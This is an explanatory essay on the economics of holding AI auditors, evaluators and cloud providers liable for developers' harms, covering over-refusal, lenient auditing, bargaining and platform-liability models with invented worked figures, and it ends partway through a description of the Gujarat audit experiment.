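# Holding auditors, evaluators and cloud providers liable for AI developers' conduct: over-compliance and deterrence

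## Gatekeepers, sanctions and deterrence: the basic ideas

Governments usually deter misconduct by punishing whoever commits it, which lawyers call primary liability. Third-party liability falls on someone else who failed to prevent the misconduct. Gatekeeper liability is third-party liability for a firm that could have stopped the misconduct by refusing to help with it. Accountants, banks and internet companies have long faced versions of it, and lawmakers are now turning their attention to the firms that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on.

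Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check its safety practices before it releases a new model. The auditor reads the testing records, interviews staff, and finds most things in order, but learns that the developer cut one set of tests short. It can sign off or refuse. If it signs off and the model then does serious damage, the auditor pays a penalty. If it refuses, a release that may have been safe is delayed or cancelled, and the developer and its would-be users bear most of the loss. Economists who study gatekeeper liability look for a penalty that leads the auditor to make this decision well.

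The intermediaries (firms that supply a developer with something it needs) that matter most here are auditors, evaluators and cloud providers. An auditor examines the developer's organisation and procedures, and can withhold its sign-off. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example to see whether it can help with a cyberattack, and can withhold a favourable finding. A cloud provider rents out the computing power on which the developer trains and runs its models, and can cut it off.

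These threats are very unequal. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main threat was to refuse to sign Facebook's two-yearly reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. By contrast, a crucial business partner can devastate a company by refusing to deal with it. Van Loo was writing about businesses such as oil companies and banks that police their contractors, but a cloud provider's power over a developer with no data centres of its own looks much more like theirs than like the auditor's.

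### What counts as a gatekeeper

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whose definition is the standard one, defined gatekeeper liability in *Gatekeepers* (1986) as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The idea grew out of his 1984 work on companies, in which the "gatekeeper strategy" meant extending liability to people such as outside directors and accountants, in case the company's own liability was too small to deter it (Kraakman, 1998, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*).

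A gatekeeper has something the wrongdoer needs and faces a sanction for supplying it improperly. A whistleblower need not meet either condition. For example, an employee who writes to a regulator about skipped tests passes on information but does not block anything.

An insurer pays for harm because a contract obliges it to, whether or not it could have prevented the accident. It can still affect how careful its customers are. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. If the law bans uninsured releases, an insurer that refuses cover does become a kind of gatekeeper. A public inspector works for the state and has legal powers. A gatekeeper generally has only its power to refuse, and it often depends on fees from the firm it is supposed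 to check.

Scholars do not always use the term this narrowly. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), complained that legal scholars were unclear about which gate the gatekeeper keeps. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, includes the whistleblower among a gatekeeper's possible roles, along with the "bouncer", who turns people away on simple grounds, and the "chaperone", who monitors and steers a client over a long relationship. The narrow meaning is more useful because a duty to refuse and a duty to report have different effects.

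### Blocking, reporting and certifying

Blocking means refusing service. A cloud provider that cuts off a developer stops its training run the same day, without waiting for any official, but it may stop an innocent developer by mistake. Reporting means telling an authority and letting it decide what to do, while the service continues.

Certifying means vouching for the developer to people who cannot check for themselves. Refusing to certify blocks a release only if a statute, customer or investor requires a certificate, so a developer whose audit is voluntary can release without one. US law requires listed companies to file annual reports certified by an independent accountant, so those companies need the certificate to comply.

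Whether an intermediary has a duty to block or to report wrongdoers also affects how it responds to the rest of the enforcement system. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, considers a state that raises the penalty on wrongdoers and reduces detection to match. An intermediary with a duty to block then takes less care, because the authorities identify fewer wrongdoers and therefore fewer failures to block them. The heavier penalty does not make blocking a stronger deterrent, because a blocked wrongdoer usually does not commit the offence and so avoids the penalty. An intermediary with a duty to report also faces less risk of liability, but each of its reports now leads to a heavier punishment, and Huang finds that it could take either more or less care overall.

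Reporting duties raise the question of what liability an intermediary should still face once it has reported. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers report any suspicion of wrongdoing to a regulator and receive immunity in return. Tuch considers an underwriter, the bank that sells a company's new shares to investors, that reports a suspicion early on. If the immunity is narrow, reporting may leave the underwriter worse off, because the report is evidence that it knew of warning signs and should have investigated further. If the immunity is broad, the underwriter has much less reason to keep investigating. An AI auditor with a duty to report would face the same problem.

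### Why punishing the developer may not be enough

Gatekeeper liability would be unnecessary if sanctions on developers worked perfectly. The example below uses invented figures to show how those sanctions are meant to work and where they fail.

A developer is about to release a model. A $30 million safety programme would cut the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm from 6% to 1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) would fall from $60 million to $10 million. Spending $30 million to avoid $50 million of expected harm is a good deal for society, but the developer will see it that way only if it expects to pay for the harm.

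The basic rule is that the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, should equal the harm (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008, *Law, Public Enforcement of*). A party then does the harmful thing only when it gains more than others lose. If h is the harm and p the chance that the authorities catch the culprit, the right fine is h/p. For an accident that causes $1 billion of harm, the fine is $1 billion if the authorities trace every such accident to the developer, and $2 billion if they trace only half.

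The economist Gary Becker also concluded in 1968 that a state can double the fine, halve the chance of detection and deter exactly as much as before. Doing so saves money, because the state needs fewer inspectors and a larger fine only transfers money. By this reasoning, the cheapest system has enormous fines and very few inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell qualify this conclusion. People who dislike risk suffer from mere exposure to a huge fine, and that suffering is a real harm. The best policy also leaves some under-deterrence, because preventing the last few harmful acts costs more in enforcement than it is worth.

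The law must also specify when the developer owes the fine. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any accident, however much care it took. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take the care the law requires, which here means running the programme. A solvent developer will run the programme under either rule.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much they lead a developer to release. Suppose the next model carries the same risks and needs the same programme, but would be worth only $34 million, all of which the developer would earn. Under strict liability the developer would pay $30 million for the programme and still bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm. It therefore drops the model, which is the right decision because the total cost exceeds the model's value. Under negligence it runs the programme, owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, and releases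 the model for a profit of $4 million, ignoring the $10 million of expected harm. Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity in this way, even when everyone is careful. Negligence is also harder to apply, because a court has to work out what the right safety programme was and whether the developer ran it. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the damage.

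All of this assumes that the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties who cannot, known in law as "judgment-proof". If the developer has $400 million in assets and the authorities trace every accident, the most it can lose under strict liability is $400 million. Reducing the chance of an accident by five percentage points therefore saves it an expected $20 million. The programme that achieves this costs $30 million, so the developer skips it.

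Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive here because running the programme removes the developer's liability entirely, which saves it 6% of $400 million, or $24 million. That is still not enough. The developer would need to have $500 million at stake before negligence led it to run the programme, and $600 million before strict liability did. Polinsky and Shavell made the general argument in 1993, about employees with few assets. Raising the fine would not help, because the developer already could not pay the old one. A giant developer could easily pay $1 billion, but the same problem returns once the possible harm exceeds its assets.

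Another way to reach the developer directly is to fine it for skipping the programme, whether or not an accident happens. Polinsky and Shavell call this an act-based sanction, and it can be far smaller than a penalty that applies only after an accident. If inspectors always detected a skipped programme, a fine of $50 million would be enough to deter the developer, and it could pay that. But inspectors would have to see inside the company. If they detect only one skipped programme in twenty, the fine has to rise to $1 billion, and the developer is again judgment-proof.

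The auditor already reads the developer's testing records before a release and can refuse to sign. Huang makes the same case for the auditors of companies about to sell shares to the public. These auditors see the accounts before investors do and know how to read them, while enforcement agencies mostly act after the fraud.

### When gatekeeper liability is worth having

An auditor's ability to help prevent misconduct is not enough to justify punishing it for failing to do so. Kraakman set four conditions for such liability in 1986, and Zittrain quotes them. The first is serious misconduct that no practicable penalty can deter, such as misconduct by a judgment-proof developer, which cannot pay the damages it owes.

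The second is that intermediaries lack good enough reasons of their own to stop it. An auditor has a reputation to lose. In Huang's account, once an auditor misses a fraud, investors trust its later clients less and those clients go elsewhere. If that worked well enough, liability would only add costs. Partnoy doubts that it does, and asks why reputation should keep gatekeepers honest when people who favour regulation believe it fails to keep companies honest.

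Third, the intermediary must be able to prevent the wrong reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whichever other intermediaries it could use. Kraakman's later survey emphasises that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends on how easily wrongdoers can get around an honest gatekeeper. Mann, in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability*, argues that payment companies are especially effective gatekeepers for online trade because there are so few of them that an illicit seller that loses one has trouble finding another. By that reasoning, a cloud provider is a stronger gatekeeper than an auditor as long as few firms rent out computing power on the necessary scale, but it cannot act as a gatekeeper for a developer that owns its data centres.

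The fourth condition is that legal rules can get the intermediary to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, which here would include safe developers who undergo the same checks.

The intermediary's assets and expertise relative to the wrongdoer's also matter, according to the survey. This is a problem for AI because a small evaluator with a few million dollars is more judgment-proof than almost any developer it tests. Threatening it with the full cost of an accident would therefore do little to deter carelessness. A modest fine for a careless evaluation, or the loss of its licence, would be a more effective threat.

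Tuch thinks the case for gatekeeper liability is "difficult if not impossible" to make to a sceptical policy maker, because such liability has to deter more cheaply than strengthening liability for the company and its managers, and that depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. (Tuch still supports the reporting proposal.) In the example above, gatekeeper liability looks attractive because the developer has $400 million and inspectors catch one case in twenty. If the developer had $700 million and there were a reliable way to trace accidents, strict liability on the developer would be enough on its own. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for AI.

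### Too much care and too little

Even a well-chosen gatekeeper can take too much care or too little. The usual standard weighs each additional bit of care against the additional harm it prevents. A chapter from the Heritage Foundation (2017) applies this standard to companies' efforts to prevent fraud by their own staff, which should continue only as long as the social benefit exceeds the marginal cost.

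Suppose the developer has skipped its programme, leaving the $50 million of avoidable expected harm, and an auditor can look for the resulting flaws in successive rounds. Each round costs society $5 million, counting the auditor's time, the developer's time and the delay to users. In each round, the auditor finds half of the remaining problems and gets the developer to fix them.

| Round | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the round | Net gain to society |
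|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $12.5 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| 3 | $6.25 million | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| 4 | $3.1 million | $5 million | –$1.9 million |

The auditor should stop after the third round. Stopping after the second would be under-compliance, or too little precaution, because a third round prevents more expected harm than it costs. Going on to a fourth would be over-compliance, or too much precaution, because that round makes the model safer but costs more than the harm it prevents. About $6 million of the original $50 million in expected harm remains after three rounds, so an accident does not by itself prove that the auditor did too little.

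An auditor can also over-comply by refusing to sign at all. If the developer then abandons a model whose benefits exceed its expected harm, the sanction on the auditor has caused over-deterrence, and society loses the model's net benefit. The auditor has little reason to consider that loss, because an intermediary gains far less from its client's activity than the client and others do. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, calls this incentive divergence.

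## Why an intermediary that bears sanctions but not benefits refuses too much

Strict liability works well on a wrongdoer that can pay, because the wrongdoer receives the gains from its conduct and also pays for the harm. By 2002 some US courts and a government task force had endorsed the same rule for internet service providers whose customers infringed copyright. Hamdani objected that a service provider will block too much if it has to pay for all of the harm but receives only a small part of the gains.

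The main example is Yale University, which gave its students free internet access. Some of them used it to swap music files through a service called Napster. In April 2000 the rock group Metallica sued Yale over the copying, and Yale immediately blocked Napster.

Suppose the law had made Yale strictly liable for its students' copying. Yale would have paid for all of the harm to the record companies but gained almost nothing from the files it let through, because the students enjoyed the music and paid Yale nothing extra for it. The students could in principle have paid Yale to take the legal risk, but no single student cared enough about Napster to organise that. Yale would have weighed only its own gains and losses, so it would have blocked Napster even if access was worth more to the students than it cost the record companies.

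The same reasoning applies to any intermediary that faces the full sanction, earns only a fee, cannot bargain with the people who would lose from a refusal, and decides based on its own payoff. Hamdani adds that the intermediary must be able to stop its client without the client's cooperation and at almost no cost to itself. An AI auditor meets Hamdani's two conditions if the law requires its signature before a release.

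Yale's decision shows how quickly an intermediary can give in when it has little to gain by resisting. It doesn't prove that Yale blocked too much, because much of the copying was unlawful and nobody measured what the rest was worth to the students.

### The approval threshold

Let B be the value of releasing a model, counting the developer and its users together. Let f be what the intermediary earns if the release goes ahead, H the harm an accident would do, and p the chance of an accident. Society gains from the release if B is greater than the expected harm, pH, so p must be below B/H. An intermediary liable for all of the harm gains f by approving and expects to lose pH, so it approves only if p is below f/H.

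If a release is worth $100 million and an accident would do $1 billion of harm, the release is worthwhile for society when the risk of an accident is below 10%. An auditor that earns $1 million from the release but is liable for all of the harm would approve it only if the risk is below 0.1%.

| Chance of an accident | Net value to society | Auditor's expected payoff from approving | Auditor's decision |
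|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $99.5 million | $0.5 million | Approve |
| 2% | $80 million | –$19 million | Refuse |
| 6% | $40 million | –$59 million | Refuse |
| 12% | –$20 million | –$119 million | Refuse |

At a 2% risk, the refusal costs society $80 million. Fifty such releases would bring $5 billion in benefits and, on average, one accident costing $1 billion, but the auditor would stop all fifty. The auditor would also refuse careful developers who ran the $30 million safety programme described earlier, because it cut the chance of an accident only to 1%, ten times the auditor's limit.

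Only the part of the fee that depends on approval counts towards f. An auditor that charges the same amount whatever it concludes gains nothing by signing, so it would refuse at any risk above zero. Hamdani's web-hosting companies are in the same position because they charge a fixed monthly fee. Removing one photograph from a customer's site costs them nothing, so even a small penalty makes them remove it.

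The developer's own judgment is an imperfect benchmark. Wu (2011) makes this point about free speech in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*. Speakers rarely capture the full value of what they say, because their audience benefits too, but this alone is not usually thought to exempt them from liability. Wu argues that intermediaries pose a special problem because they capture even less of that value than the speaker, and so suppress more speech than the speaker would.

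In the release example, suppose that the developer captures $60 million of the $100 million and its users get the rest. A solvent developer under strict liability would go ahead only if the risk was below 6%. Society would lose the releases with a risk between 6% and 10% even without an auditor. It would also lose those between 0.1% and 6% if the auditor bore the liability.

Wu gives two further reasons for intermediaries to be more cautious than their clients. A speaker usually knows the facts behind a statement and has time to gather evidence for it, while an intermediary has to judge a lot of material quickly. Speakers may also care about their reputations or causes, while a distributor gets no such satisfaction from carrying their words. The first reason readily applies to an auditor that has a few weeks to review a model the developer spent a year building.

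This assumes that the intermediary can pay. An evaluator with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, so it would approve releases with a risk of up to 10%, which happens to be the right threshold in this example. An evaluator with $2 million would approve releases with a risk of up to 50%. Excessive refusal is therefore a bigger worry with large cloud companies and audit firms than with small evaluators, unless the small ones could also lose a valuable licence.

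### Refusing instead of checking

Liability can also lead an intermediary to choose the wrong screening method. Hamdani imagines a website owner who posts photographs worth 200 each. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph causes harm of 1,000. The owner can screen them with either of two methods, each costing 20 per photograph. Method A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Method B catches 60% of the infringing photographs but also removes 10% of the lawful ones.

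| Method | Value of photographs left up | Cost of screening | Expected liability | Net value to an owner who hosts the site herself | Cost to a liable hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 190 | 20 | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| B | 170 | 20 | 40 | 110 | 60 |

An owner who hosts the site herself and pays for any infringement chooses method A, which is also best for society. A hosting company with the same liability chooses method B, because B saves it 10 in liability and the resulting loss of 20 falls on the owner. An evaluator choosing between two safety tests would have the same reason to prefer the one with more false alarms.

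Alternatively, the intermediary may not check at all. Grimmelmann (2023), in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, describes a model developed with the economist Pengfei Zhang in which a platform knows only the probability that a piece of content is harmful. The platform can remove the content, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain.

Suppose an AI auditor has the same three options, and the 2% risk is the chance that the model has a hidden flaw that is certain to cause the accident. Releasing the model without an investigation is worth $80 million to society. An investigation that would reveal any such flaw would allow a safe release 98% of the time, which is worth $98 million before the cost of investigating. Society should therefore be willing to spend up to $18 million on the investigation. The auditor would spend no more than $980,000 of its own money, because it gains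 only a 98% chance of earning $1 million. If the investigation costs $5 million, the auditor skips it and refuses to approve the release.

The developer could solve this problem by paying for the investigation, but only if the investigation can settle the matter. Hamdani expected excessive caution online to come mostly from uncertainty about the facts, since a statement that everyone knows to be false and libellous rarely has any value. A model release, by contrast, may be well worth it even if some risk of an accident remains after the most thorough testing. An auditor that shares none of the benefit would refuse the release even if it knew the risk was exactly 2%.

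### Paying the intermediary to accept the risk

One objection is that the developer has far more at stake than the auditor and can offer it a higher fee to sign. Hamdani calls this the market approach. At a 2% risk, the auditor expects to pay $20 million in sanctions, so a fee of $21 million would leave it with the same $1 million as before. A developer that captures $60 million of the release's value would still make $39 million after paying that fee, so the release would go ahead.

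The higher fee also makes the developer take account of the risk. If the chance of an accident were 12%, the auditor would charge $121 million, which is more than the release is worth to everyone combined. Because the fee is due before the release, it can deter even a developer that could never pay for the accident itself. If bargaining went this smoothly, holding the auditor liable would make a judgment-proof developer take account of the risk, which holding the developer liable could not do.

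Hamdani agrees that the parties have good reason to make such a deal. In the photograph example, switching from method B to method A benefits the owner by 20 and costs the hosting company 10, so both are better off if the owner pays the company anything between 10 and 20. The disagreement is about how often the parties will reach a deal.

The developer and the auditor first have to agree on the risk. Suppose the developer believes the chance of an accident is 2% and the auditor believes it is 7%. The auditor asks for $71 million, and a developer that captures only $60 million of the benefit turns it down. Even if the developer is right, it will struggle to prove it, because a developer with a dangerous model would also say 2%. An auditor that cannot tell safe developers from dangerous ones has to charge for the average risk, so the safest developers are the first to leave (adverse selection).

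Bargaining also has to be easy. One developer can negotiate with one auditor fairly easily, but it is much harder for thousands of people who would each lose a little from a refusal, like the Yale students. They may not even know about the refusal. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some of its users' outgoing messages for months before those users found out that it was doing so deliberately. Hamdani notes that if an intermediary promises to be less strict, its customers have difficulty checking that it keeps the promise and more difficulty proving in court that it did not.

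The deal may look bad in court too. When a group sued Netcom, a hosting company, over a user's copyright infringement, it cited Netcom's advertised promise of a "regulation-free" service as a reason to hold the company liable. The court was not persuaded, but a cautious company would still hesitate to make such a promise. An AI auditor would have more reason to hesitate, because after an accident, a $21 million fee for a $1 million audit would look very much as if the developer had bought the auditor's approval.

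The developer could instead promise to reimburse the auditor for any sanction. Wu objects that such a promise has value only if the intermediary can realistically collect. A developer with $400 million in assets could cover at most $400 million of a $1 billion sanction. At a 2% risk of sanction, the promise is worth $8 million to the auditor, which would still want another $12 million up front. A young company may not have the cash, even if it is confident that nothing will go wrong.

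Last, for bargaining to work, the developer must capture enough of the release's value to cover the fee. If it gives its model away and expects to make only $15 million from related services, it will not pay a $21 million fee. The other $85 million of benefit goes to users, who have no practical way to contribute, so society loses a release worth $80 million net. Bargaining therefore works best for profitable commercial releases with well-understood risks, and worst for free releases whose benefits are spread widely.

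### Competition, profit-sharing and ownership

Competition between auditors does not solve the problem if they all face the same liability. Developers would avoid an auditor that refused too often, but every other auditor would also expect to lose $20 million by approving the release. Competition can stop an auditor from demanding $50 million for its signature, but the fee still would not fall back to $1 million.

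However, competition can make refusals more costly to the auditor. If the developer would otherwise have hired it for another nine years at $1 million a year, and would leave after a refusal, then f is closer to $10 million and the auditor's threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. This is a large improvement, but the auditor would still refuse at 2%. Fear of losing clients can also make an auditor too lenient if its liability is small.

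Hamdani gives reasons why customers punish overcautious intermediaries less than one might expect. An internet provider known for lax policing attracts customers who plan to break the law, which raises its legal costs and therefore its prices. Customers also care more about speed and price than about how the provider handles complaints, and switching is inconvenient. Few people choose a university for its internet policy. A survey of fifty universities in 2000 found that 34% had blocked Napster. Universities began to refuse the music industry's requests only as press attention grew, and Hamdani suggests that bad publicity restrained them more than competition did.

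Giving the intermediary a share of the profits addresses the problem more directly. An auction site that takes a percentage of each sale loses money whenever it removes a listing, so it has some reason to keep lawful ones. In the release example, an auditor that received 10% of the total value would earn $10 million and approve releases with a risk of up to 1%. It would need 20% to break even at a 2% risk, and all $100 million to have the same threshold as society.

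An intermediary can refuse too much even when it receives a large share of the benefits. In an example from Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), a platform earns 30 from hosting some content, which is worth another 15 to users and does harm of 40 to other people. The content is worth hosting because its total benefits of 45 exceed the harm. But if the platform has to pay for all of the harm, it loses 10 by hosting the content and therefore removes it, even though it captures two-thirds of the benefits. If damages were reduced to 25, which is the harm minus the users' benefit, the platform would host the content.

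The share also has to depend on the particular decision. Wu points out that websites earn advertising revenue from their users' posts, but lose very little of it when they delete any one post. Similarly, an auditor with a share in a developer's overall profits would lose little if the developer lost one minor product.

An ownership stake is a kind of profit share, and some cloud companies own stakes in the AI developers they supply. Suppose a cloud provider earns $1 million from a release and also owns 10% of a developer that gains $60 million. The provider's total gain is about $7 million, which raises its threshold to 0.7%. The stake makes it seven times more tolerant of risk, but still far too cautious if it is liable for all the harm. If it has little or no liability, the stake gives it a reason to ignore the risk.

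### When a higher price drives out harmful firms

So far this section has treated the intermediary as deciding about one client at a time. An intermediary with many clients can also charge all of them more to cover its expected liability, which may affect which clients stay. Hamdani assumed that liability was meant to prevent misconduct, not to shrink the intermediary's business. The economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier study a case in which the higher price itself prevents misconduct.

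*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects firms with users. Some firms are safe and others are harmful. The harmful firms gain more from each interaction, but they also cause harm more often, and the damage they do exceeds their value. The platform charges every firm the same price and cannot tell the two types apart unless it spends money on audits, which it can use to find and block harmful firms. When harm occurs, the firm pays what it can, and the law may make the platform pay some or all of the rest.

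The outcome depends on which developers would leave first if the cloud provider raised its price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has four developers as customers, three safe and one harmful. Each safe developer gains $50 million from the computing power, before paying for it, and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. The harmful developer gains $80 million by cutting corners and has an 11% chance of causing such an accident. Nobody else gains. The harmful developer should not be operating, because its expected harm of $110 million exceeds its $80 million gain.

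| | If each developer can pay $400 million in damages | If each developer can pay $100 million in damages |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a safe developer will pay for service | $46 million | $49 million |
| Most that the harmful developer will pay for service | $36 million | $69 million |

When developers can pay $400 million in damages, their own liability makes the harmful developer willing to pay less for the service than the safe ones. The provider can charge $36 million each and keep all four customers, for $144 million in total, or charge $46 million each and keep only the three safe ones, for $138 million. A provider with no liability chooses the lower price, so the harmful developer stays.

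Now suppose the provider is liable for the remaining $600 million of any accident. At the lower price it expects to pay $84 million in damages, which leaves it $60 million. At the higher price it expects to pay $18 million, which leaves it $120 million. So it raises the price, and the harmful developer leaves. The provider doesn't have to refuse or audit anyone, or know which developer is harmful.

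When developers can pay only $100 million in damages, the same price rise drives out the safe developers first, because the harmful developer has little to fear from liability and will pay the provider up to $69 million. The order switches at $300 million in damages, where both types will pay the provider the same amount. With the $100 million limit, the provider charges $49 million to keep the safe developers and has to rely on audits to find the harmful one.

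Hamdani's problem returns if the provider is liable for the remaining $900 million. The provider then expects to pay $99 million in damages for a harmful developer that pays it $49 million, so it loses $50 million by keeping that developer. Society loses only $30 million, because the developer's own $20 million profit is a benefit to society but not to the provider. As a result, the provider spends too much on audits. Hua and Spier conclude that the provider should bear only part of the remaining harm, about $718 million in this example.

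The two analyses differ more sharply over mistakes. Hamdani's hosting company removes too many lawful photographs. When Hua and Spier allow for audits that sometimes block safe firms by mistake, the platform audits less, and the best level of liability for it stays the same or rises. The difference comes from how much the intermediary earns. The hosting company loses nothing when it removes a lawful photograph, but the platform charges safe firms the most they are willing to pay, so it loses a lot of money whenever it blocks one. A dominant cloud provider that can charge AI developers nearly everything the service is worth to them would behave more like the platform, while an auditor that earns $1 million from a $100 million release would behave more like the hosting company.

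The case for making a platform liable also depends on who suffers the harm. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary, and may do damage, if customers can see how carefully a platform audits and take all of the harm into account when they buy, because a careless platform then earns less. Liability becomes useful when customers underestimate the danger, cannot observe the audits, or are not the ones who get hurt. A serious AI accident could easily hurt people who never used the model. Competition between platforms can likewise reduce the need for liability if users choose the safer one, but bystanders have no say in that choice.

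An important limitation of the model is that its main version fixes the number of harmful firms, so making the platform liable cannot make firms more careless. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, lets sellers choose how much to invest in safety and finds that they invest less when the platform shares the liability. Making platforms liable by law can then leave consumers better or worse off. Zennyo finds that it is less likely to help when sellers are judgment-proof, which is when Hua and Spier recommend it, but agrees with them that liability encourages platforms to screen such sellers. AI developers choose how much to spend on safety, so a cloud provider's liability should be added to theirs, not replace it.

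### Limiting liability by category

To prevent excessive refusals, some scholars would rule out whole categories of third-party liability, which Hamdani calls the restrictive approach. The legal scholar Michael Meyerson, for example, proposed making a distributor liable for someone else's speech only if it knew that a court had already found the speech illegal. A similar rule for AI might make an auditor liable only for approving a release that a regulator had already prohibited. The auditor would then have no reason to refuse a release with a 2% risk.

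It would also have no reason to refuse a release with a 20% risk, which would do $200 million of expected harm for $100 million of benefit. A developer with $400 million in assets would expect to pay only $80 million in damages, so if it captured the whole benefit it would go ahead and make $20 million, while society would lose $100 million. Spier and Van Loo make the same complaint about the broad immunity that US law gives online platforms, which in effect always sets damages at zero. They accept that excessive damages lead platforms to remove too much, but argue that this is a reason to choose the damages carefully. They add that platforms need users and sellers to survive, which discourages them from removing too many.

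Hamdani rejects both blanket immunity and relying entirely on the market, because the gap between an intermediary's incentives and its client's varies widely between businesses. A university that provides free internet access has almost nothing to lose by blocking, while an auction site loses a commission. It would be a mistake to treat them alike, or to treat an auditor on a fixed fee like a cloud company that owns part of the developer.

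Wu defends immunity for intermediaries but would withhold it in two situations. One is when the supposed intermediary is speaking for itself, as when a blogger repeats a rumour. The other is when the liability is for a wrong that only the intermediary could have committed. For example, an internet provider that promises to scan a customer's email for viruses and fails to do so should be liable for breaking its promise, even though somebody else wrote the virus.

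By that reasoning, an AI auditor could claim immunity from liability for the developer's accident, but not for failing to carry out the audit it had agreed to. The distinction is sensible, but it does not settle how much a careless auditor should pay. An auditor that could owe $1 billion for one missed test, and was unsure what a court would count as a proper audit, would still have a strong reason to refuse the work.

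## Why an intermediary paid by the developer can be too lenient

An auditor can approve releases too easily because the developer usually picks it, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again. Liability can be too weak to offset this incentive, since accidents are rare, may come years after the audit, and may be hard to connect to anything the auditor did. A small audit firm also could not pay for a $1 billion accident. An auditor that earned $1 million from a release and had to pay for all of a $1 billion accident would refuse releases that are well worth making, but few real auditors are in that position.

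### When the auditor approves everything

As before, f is the part of the fee that depends on approval and p is the chance of an accident. Let R be the future fees that the auditor would lose by refusing, d the chance that investigators trace a failure back to the auditor, and L the most that a court or regulator can make it pay. The auditor approves if

f + R > p × d × L

Suppose f is $1 million, R is $20 million, d is 0.2 and L is $50 million. The auditor gains $21 million by signing and expects to pay only $10 million even if an accident is certain, so it approves the release whatever the risk. A release with a 50% chance of a $1 billion accident and benefits of $100 million would cost society a net $400 million on average, but the auditor would still expect to gain $16 million by approving it.

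This auditor also has no reason to pay for an investigation of the risk, because no result would change its decision. Light liability can lead an auditor to approve without checking, just as heavy liability can lead it to refuse.

The figures are invented, but the pressures they illustrate are common. A developer that needs an audit for every new model is worth much more to the auditor than the fee for one job, and other developers may hear about a refusal and stay away. Delay weakens the deterrent further. At an interest rate of 10%, a $50 million penalty due in ten years is equivalent to about $19 million today, and the person who signed the report may have retired by then. Raising the penalty above $50 million would not add to the deterrent if the firm has only $50 million.

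The right limit for society in this example is a 10% risk. If investigators traced every failure, the auditor would still approve risks of up to 42%. If instead the auditor had no future fees at stake, only the $1 million fee, its limit would fall to exactly 10%, even with the same weak sanctions.

Audits can be too lenient even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a one-in-five chance of missing the flaw in a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires three auditors and publishes only the most favorable report has a 49% chance of getting a clean one.

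### Why reputation may not help

The usual reply is that concern for its reputation keeps an auditor strict even if it faces no legal liability, because an auditor that passes dangerous models should lose its clients.

The same formula can include the business from other clients that the auditor would lose if investigators traced a failure to it. Let G be that loss, so the total at risk is L + G. In the example, G would have to exceed $55 million before the auditor refused even a release certain to cause an accident, and it would have to reach $1 billion to lower the limit to 10%. A global accounting firm might have that much to lose, but a small AI evaluator does not.

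Reputation also depends on outsiders being able to recognise a bad audit. *Green Gatekeepers* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2024) discusses firms that certify products as "carbon neutral" or "sustainable", qualities that buyers cannot verify even after using the product. AI safety is similarly hard to verify. In the example, a model with a 20% chance of a serious accident is twice as risky as it should be, yet four times out of five there is no accident and the auditor that passed it looks competent.

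When something goes wrong, a careless evaluator can plausibly blame the limits of testing. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that evaluations often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results get noisier as testers move from single models to systems of several AI agents. If careful evaluators also miss problems, the public can't learn much from a missed problem about how careful the evaluator was.

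New evaluators also have little reputation to lose and need their first large clients. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so an evaluator that offends one could lose a large part of its possible market.

When clients choose their auditors, an auditor can gain from a reputation for leniency, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They tested what happens when clients lose that choice.

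### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollutants in the air and water. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

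The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, as one would expect if their findings did not depend on the facts.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

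- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew these back-checks might happen but not when.
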